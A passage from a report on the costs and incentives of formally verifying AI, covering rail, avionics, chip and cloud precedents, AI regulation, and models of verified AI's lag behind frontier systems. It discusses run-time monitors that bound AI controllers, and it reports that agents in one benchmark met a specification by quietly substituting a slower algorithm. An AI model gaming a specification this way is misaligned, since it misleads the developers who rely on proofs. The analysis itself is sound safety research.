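In Paris, the demand for proof seems to have come from the buyer, RATP, rather than from a standard. Line 14 opened three years before the first edition of EN 50128. In 2002, French law began to require an independent safety assessor for urban rail systems. This made evidence compulsory, but it was RATP that decided some of the evidence should be proof. Bonvoisin explains that RATP still wanted to make up its own mind. It continued its own assessments and promoted formal methods in its calls for tender.

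The railway standard lets developers avoid proof. CENELEC "highly recommends" formal proof for checking software components at SIL 3 and 4, but developers can choose between two approved packages. One consists of formal proof, testing and a measure of how much code the tests reach. The other replaces proof with static analysis, which can include design reviews and tracing how data moves through the program. The assessor must accept either package if the developer has applied it correctly. Since both include testing, a proof saves a railway supplier less than it can save an aircraft maker under DO-333.

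Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues describe most avionics development as still based on informal specifications, reviews and hand-written tests. Because all airliner manufacturers face much the same rules, this suggests that the rules alone are not enough to create demand for proof. Lecomte (2020), in *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods*, calls industrial uses of formal methods exceptions, and lists the lack of an explicit market requirement among the usual explanations.

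Authorities also have little reason to demand more, because testing has a good record. Moy and Ledinot knew of no deaths between 1992 and 2013 that investigators had blamed on software failing to implement its requirements. Faulty requirements have been more dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met the specification would not have prevented the crashes.

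Certification therefore seems to allow proof but not require it. Airbus and the metro suppliers were well placed to use proof because they had large verification bills, products they would update for decades, and staff who could learn the methods. A company with one product and no specialists would probably find testing cheaper.

### The cost in time

Certification is also slow. Airbus had used proofs for nearly a decade before the standard fully recognized them, and the previous version of the standard had lasted 19 years. Wiels's *Formal Methods in Aerospace* explains that manufacturers still negotiate the details with the authorities for each aircraft. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* came out of a study the agency commissioned in 2012 because it expected applicants and authorities to need more guidance than DO-333 provided.

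A delay of this kind hurts a start-up that needs revenue soon, but it can help a verified product already on the market, because a general-purpose rival must go through the same process before it can enter. Suppose general models improve threefold each year, but each new version must be assessed for two years before railways can use it. The version customers can buy is then always two years old and only a ninth as good as the newest. A verified controller would have to keep up with the approved version, not the newest one.

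### Chips after the Pentium bug

Some companies have paid for proof without a regulator requiring it. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. The chip used a lookup table for division, and five needed entries were missing. Intel estimated that only one random division in nine billion would go wrong. At that rate, a billion random tests would have had about a 10% chance of finding the fault. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed one, but it dropped that condition after a public outcry and took a $475 million charge.

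Chip makers have strong reasons to avoid a repeat, because they cannot correct a circuit with a download. AMD, Intel's main competitor, soon had researchers prove its own division algorithm correct. Intel built up a team for arithmetic proofs. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) describes how Intel later made formal verification the main check on the part of a processor that carries out its basic instructions, and dropped the usual tests designed to reach every part of the design. The work took about 20 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that would cost $6 million, or little more than 1% of the Pentium charge.

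*Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes formal verification tools as routine in hardware development. Chips suit these tools unusually well because arithmetic has an exact, undisputed specification and a company can spread the cost of a proof over millions of identical products.

### Amazon's cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other companies. It handles so many requests that an error with a one-in-a-billion chance may happen every day, so even rare errors can do great damage. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) explain that AWS engineers began in 2011 to write precise models of their designs in a language called TLA+. A program then searches every state the model can reach. In one database design, it found a fault that reviews and tests had missed and that could occur only after a sequence of 35 steps. Engineers typically took two to three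 weeks to learn enough TLA+ to get useful results.

This method checks a simplified design, often with only a few machines, so the real code can still contain mistakes. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* describes how AWS checked the code itself for ShardStore, the software that stores customers' data on disk, using "lightweight formal methods". Engineers wrote a much simpler program with the same intended behaviour and automatically compared its behaviour with ShardStore's. The checks kept 16 problems out of the live service. AWS did not attempt a full proof, because its engineers were constantly changing the software.

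AWS paid for proof of the software that decides whether a customer's request has permission to proceed. The system handles a billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team spent four years rebuilding it in Dafny and proving that it followed its specification. The new version was three times as fast. The proof made this speedup possible because engineers could rewrite delicate code without fear of giving the wrong person access.

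AWS thus gained speed as well as protection from failure, and a similar benefit could sell verified AI. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* presents correctness as central to the security and reliability that customers expect. Intel and AWS both lose money from their own mistakes, either directly or through lost customers, and both use each proof on an enormous scale. AWS still chose cheaper methods wherever they were good enough.

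### AI on trains and aircraft

CENELEC's European railway standard is the strictest of the rules that now apply to AI. It lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" for safety-related software at every safety integrity level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A developer may still use them if it documents its reasons, but the assessor may refuse. A proof could strengthen the developer's case, but under the standard it might not be enough.

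EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026) describes a draft amendment that CENELEC's members are preparing. The amendment would clarify the rules on AI without relaxing them, because standards for verifying AI in fields like rail are still at an early stage. It would give examples of AI in work that is not safety-critical.

The standard leaves more room for a gatekeeper. At all four levels, CENELEC recommends the "safety bag", an independent monitor that stops the main computer from doing anything unsafe. A supplier could let an AI system plan the most efficient way to drive a train, while a small monitor with a proof keeps the train within its speed and distance limits. The assessor would then concentrate on the monitor, which contains no AI. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, offers a similar option for small unmanned aircraft, using a run-time monitor to bound the behaviour of complex functions.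 These rules create a market for proofs about the software around the AI, where proof also reduces performance the least.

Aviation authorities are trying to adapt their rules to neural networks. DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to lines of code, which they cannot do for a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for AI that assists or works alongside a crew, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed rules. EASA asks for evidence about the training data, the training process and the behaviour of the finished network.

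Proof could supply some of this evidence. In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined a network that predicts how long a mechanical part will last. A verifier could, for example, prove that a small change in a sensor reading never causes a large change in the prediction. No AI rule has come closer to DO-333. But EASA treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence, and its first rules concentrate on AI with a human in charge. Rules for controllers that act alone, where a guarantee would be worth most, will come later.

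### The AI Act, insurers and auditors

The EU's AI Act covers far more products. It classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water, among many other uses. A grid controller could therefore fall under the act whether or not it is verified. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test the systems, and make them suitably accurate and robust, but the act does not require a proof.

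These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards that would explain how to comply were late. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move the start date to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. A supplier that hoped the act would bring in customers has to stay in business for another year or more before the rules apply.

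Even then, the commercial incentive may be weak. In most high-risk categories, including electricity supply, the developer can assess its own system without an outside body. A developer that chooses its own tests has less reason to buy a proof than one that faces an independent assessor and a fixed list of objectives. The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but the act does not require anyone to follow it. For the most capable general-purpose models, the act requires evaluations and adversarial testing, which frontier companies already do.

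The EU's machinery rules could create stronger demand in a smaller market. From 20 January 2027, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. A proof might help satisfy the assessor, but the rules give it no special status.

Liability could also make proof worth paying for. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person does not have to show that the developer was careless, and in technically complex cases a court can presume that the product was defective. A proof might help a developer rebut that presumption, but not if the specification left out the hazard that caused the injury.

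Whether this would cover the cost depends on the size of the possible loss. The grid controller in the report's opening illustration cost an extra £15 million a year to model, prove and monitor. If a blackout cost its operator £1.5 billion, the proof would pay for itself by reducing the annual chance of a blackout by one percentage point. If the operator had to pay only £50 million and the public bore the rest, the reduction would have to be 30 percentage points, which is possible only if a blackout was otherwise likely every few years.

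Insurers would have to believe the proof before they cut a premium for it. So far, many have preferred to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The start-up AIUC does insure AI agents, basing its cover on audits in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. Such a scheme can already benefit developers with good test records, but a developer offering a proof would first have to persuade the insurer that the proof covers the losses in the policy.

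The newest source of demand for proof is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards are settled.

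Auditing a company's controls also differs from certifying a product. An audit might confirm that a laboratory tests its models before release and can shut down a misbehaving agent. A proof about a grid controller would not help a laboratory pass such an audit, and a laboratory could pass without proving anything. Proof would be more likely to help if the standards covered particular safeguards, such as the software that limits what an agent can access, because that software can have an exact specification. DO-333 worked by naming the tests that a proof could replace. The accord has no such list yet, so a laboratory cannot save money by replacing tests with proofs.

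## Does verification overhead leave verified AI permanently behind?

Where no rule requires proof, a verified system has to keep up with general-purpose AI well enough for people to choose it. If verification mostly adds computing, verified AI should stay roughly one to three years behind, because the computing needed for a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Verification work that only people can do makes the delay longer. On tasks that nobody can specify, the gap grows as general-purpose AI improves.

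### Three patterns of lag

In a hypothetical industry, the value of a general-purpose system doubles each year until no waste is left to remove. The table gives invented annual values, in millions of pounds, for that system and three verified rivals.

| System | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 100 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Verified, always one year late | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
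| Verified, always half the value | 50 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Verified, but shut out of tasks that are hard to specify | 40 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If a rival doubles in value every year for three years and then stops improving, a verified system that runs one year late will look identical over those three years to one that always has half the rival's value. Only the late system catches up once the rival stops. The other stays at half, perhaps because its proof rests on a cautious model that rules out many good actions. An investor who saw only the first three years could not tell whether the handicap was temporary.

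The system in the last row keeps improving for a while, but its share of the general-purpose system's value falls from 40% to under 18% because the general-purpose system has begun doing work for which nobody can write a specification.

### How long a delay does extra computing cause?

Suppose a verified system takes k times as much computing to build as an unverified one of the same ability, and both developers have the same budget. Suppose also that better methods divide the computing needed for any given ability by g each year. The verified developer can afford today's frontier ability once its cost has fallen by a factor of k. That takes d years, where

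g^d = k, so d = ln k / ln g.

The best estimate of g for training is about 6. If k is 10, the delay is 2.30/1.79, or about 1.3 years. If k is 100, it is about 2.6 years, so a tenfold increase in the overhead adds only 1.3 years. The estimate of g is based on three families of Meta's models, with values from 4 to 20. For k = 10, the delay would be 1.7 years if g is 4 and nine months if g is 20.

A short delay can still mean a large difference in ability. The length of the software tasks that frontier models can finish has been growing about tenfold a year, so a verified system 1.3 years behind would manage tasks about a nineteenth as long. It could do a two-hour job when the frontier model could do a 40-hour one.

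Unequal budgets lengthen the delay because their ratio multiplies k. Anthropic's research computing in early 2026 cost at least 400 times ARIA's yearly budget for *Safeguarded AI*. A team with that budget gap and a k of 10 would be about 4.6 years behind if it trained its own models instead of renting a frontier model.

Nobody has measured k for a useful verified controller. Forum critics of an early version of Dalrymple's plan objected that it lacked prototypes. One wanted small working versions that tested the most doubtful steps, and expected those versions to fail. Another still supported the plan but hesitated to recommend such work to policymakers, mainly because of the missing prototypes.

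The overhead may also change over time. If efficiency in verified work improves by a factor s each year instead of g, the delay after t years is

d = (ln k + t ln(g/s)) / ln g.

With k = 10, g = 6 and s = 3, the delay grows by almost five months every year and reaches 3.2 years after five years. With s = 12, the overhead halves every year and disappears after 3.3 years. Verified AI therefore catches up only if the cost of verification falls faster than the cost of AI in general.

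### The limit set by human review

Writing proofs has been getting cheaper very quickly, but computing is only part of the overhead. Suppose a tenth of the original effort was human review that nobody can speed up, and AI does everything else m times faster. The total speed-up is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/m).

The project goes 5.3 times faster if m is 10 and 9.2 times faster if m is 100, but no value of m can make it more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

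The share of human work varies widely between projects. Writing the specification and formal design took 2% of the effort on seL4 and its main proof, so AI could in principle speed up a similar project about 45-fold even if people still did that part at the old speed. On New York's Canarsie subway line, engineers spent 28 of 55 person-months formalising the requirements. If people still had to do all of that work at the old speed, even instant proofs and tests would not quite double the project's pace.

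A six-month review also adds six months to the delay, however cheap computing becomes. This matters less if the specification can be reused with a new AI model, as it can on a power grid whose voltage limits stay the same when a better controller is installed. It matters more if the specification grows with the product. The trusted text behind the Signal proofs takes 260 hours to read. If it doubled in length every year, after three years one reader would need a full year of 40-hour weeks to read it. More readers would help only as far as they could divide the work.

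Software written by general-purpose AI needs review too. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that reviewing software, rather than writing it, is now the bottleneck everywhere. With a proof, a reviewer might read a 25-line specification instead of the whole program. Verified software could then reach careful customers sooner than unverified software. But Lahiri observes that many developers now accept AI-written code with little or no review, and a proof would save no review time for a supplier that already skips review.

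AI can probably speed up some of the human work as well. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation project in which AI reviewed and refined the specification before code generation began. This approach took about a sixth as long as the project's other approach, and the first program the AI wrote was correct. If all human review could shrink sixfold, the tenfold limit would rise to 60-fold. One project is weak evidence for that, but it is a reason not to treat the human share as fixed.

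### The argument that bounded systems keep pace

The most optimistic argument starts from the difference between finding a proof and checking one. In Ammann's plan, AI searches for proofs "while the checker stays small and trusted". Each new frontier model then speeds up the search, which is the slow part of verification, without requiring a larger checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Provably safe systems*. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so an AI that can see how to split a problem has far fewer candidates to search. In their simplified example, a proof of length 2n has 2^(2n) candidates, while two separate proofs of length n have 2^n + 2^n in total. If n is 20, that is about a trillion candidates compared with about two million.

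Tests of AI agents support this part of the argument. In *Vero* (2026), agents had to build whole collections of verified software from given specifications, and GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the specifications. Other agents met 83.9% of those that needed no intermediate theorems, but only 50.6% of those that needed a chain of four or more. GPT-5.5 completed these long chains, so the difficulty lay in the weaker models, not the method. However, agents sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specification. If a developer had chosen the original for its speed, the proven version could be slower and still pass.

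Tegmark and Omohundro go further and propose replacing powerful neural networks with ordinary verified code. They argue that networks are unusually good at learning but have no special advantage once trained, so a verified replacement need not lose any performance. If they are right, verified AI would arrive later than unverified AI but would not be permanently worse. However, the replacement requires first extracting what the network has learned, and Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may take AI of roughly human ability, which could come too late. Making even small language models readable takes a lot of resources, which suggests that extraction will be difficult.

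Dalrymple and Ammann rely less on replacing the network than on the tools ARIA now funds for frontier models to use. Ammann also wants to raise the limit set by human review. Her programme is developing software that would point reviewers to hidden assumptions and odd cases in a specification, so that a small team could supervise a much larger fleet of agents. The software would also record where each choice came from. If this works, the human share of the effort could keep falling as the number of agents grows.

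### Can AI write the specifications?

A small checker is no help if the specification is wrong. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a good specification helps and how often AI can write one. The team took 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with a known fix, and built a formal specification for each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the problems unaided and 95.1% when given the correct specification. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every test were still flawed, so proof could catch errors that the tests missed.

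Claude did no better when it had to write its own specification than when it had none. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour. For example, in one of the 500 problems, a plotting program drew its axes too small and cut off part of a histogram. The correct specification requires the frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch at least one. A specification with only the first condition would accept a frame a thousand times too large.

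Ma and colleagues built the correct specifications with a system that had access to the known fixes, so the gain of ten percentage points measures the benefit of perfect specifications, which a developer with a new problem would not have. Newer models may write better specifications, but as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches a request in ordinary language. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) likewise urges special care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof.

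Some verification work needs to be done only once. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One encoding program still had a defect because its specification did not match the official standard. If standards bodies published their standards in a form that proof tools could read, developers would not each have to translate them and risk the same mistake. This would work for encryption, which has official standards, but not for tasks such as answering customer complaints, because no standards body could specify what makes a reply good.

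### Secret weights

Keeping pace also requires access to the latest models. A team that only needs a model to write proofs or propose actions can use it through an API as soon as the developer releases it. A proof about the network itself requires the weights, which frontier companies usually keep secret. An outside team would have to wait for a downloadable model of similar ability, which would add to the delay.

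The company that owns the weights could produce the proof itself, but customers would need to know that the proof applies to the network they are using. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems. The relevant tools include zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, but they take extra computing and so would increase k. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives a lasting advantage to designs like Damare and colleagues' microgrid, whose proof does not depend on the network.

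### When only the best will do

A delay of 1.3 years is tolerable for a buyer with a fixed requirement. If a grid operator needs a controller that can balance supply and demand within set limits, one that matches last year's best may be good enough. But in high-speed trading, a slightly better rival can take most of the profit, so a system that is always a year late might never earn anything. A network defense tool that is a year behind could also fail against attackers who use the newest models.

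Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argues more broadly in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* that if safe methods are less efficient, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk. Preventing this, he says, would take global coordination. Dalrymple's game has the same difficulty, since a lone safe player nearly always loses. The same constant delay can therefore be harmless in one market and fatal in another.

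### Does a safety tax have to last?

The forum entry *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing between paying a safety tax and reducing it. Developers might pay it because they are persuaded individually or helped to reach a joint agreement. Researchers can reduce it by advancing types of AI that are easier to make safe, such as verified code that replaces a neural network. They can also make existing types safer, for example by putting a gatekeeper around a frontier model.

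Christiano's own goal is a method whose share of resources falls towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. For example, if every hundredfold increase in spending on capabilities required only a tenfold increase in spending on safety, safety spending would fall from 10% of capabilities spending to 1% and then to 0.1%. He sets this demanding goal because a competitive method is easy to recognise, but it is very hard to know how uncompetitive another one is, and the missing estimates of k support his view.

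The proof checker meets this standard, since a more powerful AI does not need a bigger one. World models do not meet it yet, because Christiano wants methods that need no extra engineering for each field, and someone has to model the grid and the hospital separately. His standard may be stricter than a buyer's, though, because a grid operator who insists on a guarantee will accept overhead that a software company would refuse.

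In *Safety tax functions*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the safety tax as changing with capability. Some safety problems have lasting solutions, such as fire-resistant materials, which keep working in much larger buildings than first envisioned. Others, such as computer security, need continuing investment because each advance opens new ways to attack. He expects most technologies to combine the two, with a tax that rises to a peak and then settles at a lower level. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

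Verification fits this description well. A sound checker is close to a permanent solution, while a model of a changing power grid needs continual work. The peak matters commercially because a developer could go bankrupt before the tax falls, for example, from 60% to a long-run level of 2%.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that safety work can make AI more capable. It quotes earlier research in which training models to behave well made those with fewer than about ten billion parameters less capable, but not larger ones. This shows that an alignment tax can disappear with scale, but the research concerned training, not proof. A closer precedent is AWS's verified authorisation software, which ran three times as fast as the old version. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) points out that researchers have used "alignment tax" without defining it mathematically and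 that the losses from safety training differ between tasks, so a single figure for all of AI would mean little.

One reader of *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* expected less safe AI systems, rather than people, to build very safe AI, just as people use crude tools to make precise ones. The reader thought proofs would probably play no part. Another reader replied that Dalrymple's plan doesn't rule out help from weaker AI, and asked how anyone would know they had succeeded without a proof.

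ARIA's programme has since moved towards both readers' positions by relying on unverified frontier models to write proofs. But if unverified models always have to come first, verified AI's delay can shrink but never disappear. Kolly and Segerie saw a danger in this order because the early plan needed AI close to human ability, which would leave little time to finish it before someone built a more powerful system without the safeguards.

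### Which pattern fits which task?

The table matches types of task with the pattern that seems most likely for each, and the condition it depends on.

| Type of task | Likely pattern | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Software with an official standard, such as encryption | Constant delay, perhaps shrinking to almost nothing | AI does nearly all the proof work and the standard rarely changes |
| Control of well-understood machinery, such as a power grid | Constant delay, plus a constant loss from caution | The proof survives a change of AI model, and better data gradually reduces the caution |
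| Image recognition with proven robustness | Constant fraction of frontier accuracy | Training for proof continues to cost accuracy at every scale |
| Large systems whose requirements keep changing | Widening gap | Specifications grow faster than people and AI can review them |
| Open-ended work, such as advice or negotiation | Widening gap | Nobody finds a useful specification |

The grid could move between patterns, depending on whether engineers collect better data. Without better data, their controller would always run the lines below their true capacity and deliver a constant fraction of the possible savings. Collecting it would turn most of the handicap into a delay. Changing requirements might also become manageable if AI learned to write faithful specifications, but Ma and colleagues' results suggest that writing them takes more than better proof search.

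Many jobs combine tasks from several rows, and a developer could pay the overhead only on the dangerous ones, as *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes. The delay formula also works for running costs if g is the factor by which the price of a fixed ability falls each year, which Roodman put at about 13. Paying 100 times as much for every action would then cause a delay of 1.8 years. Paying that much for only 0.1% of actions would raise the total cost by about 10% and cause a delay of about two weeks. The post suggests designing the work so that dangerous actions have to pass through the safeguard, just as companies let only a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else send a request.
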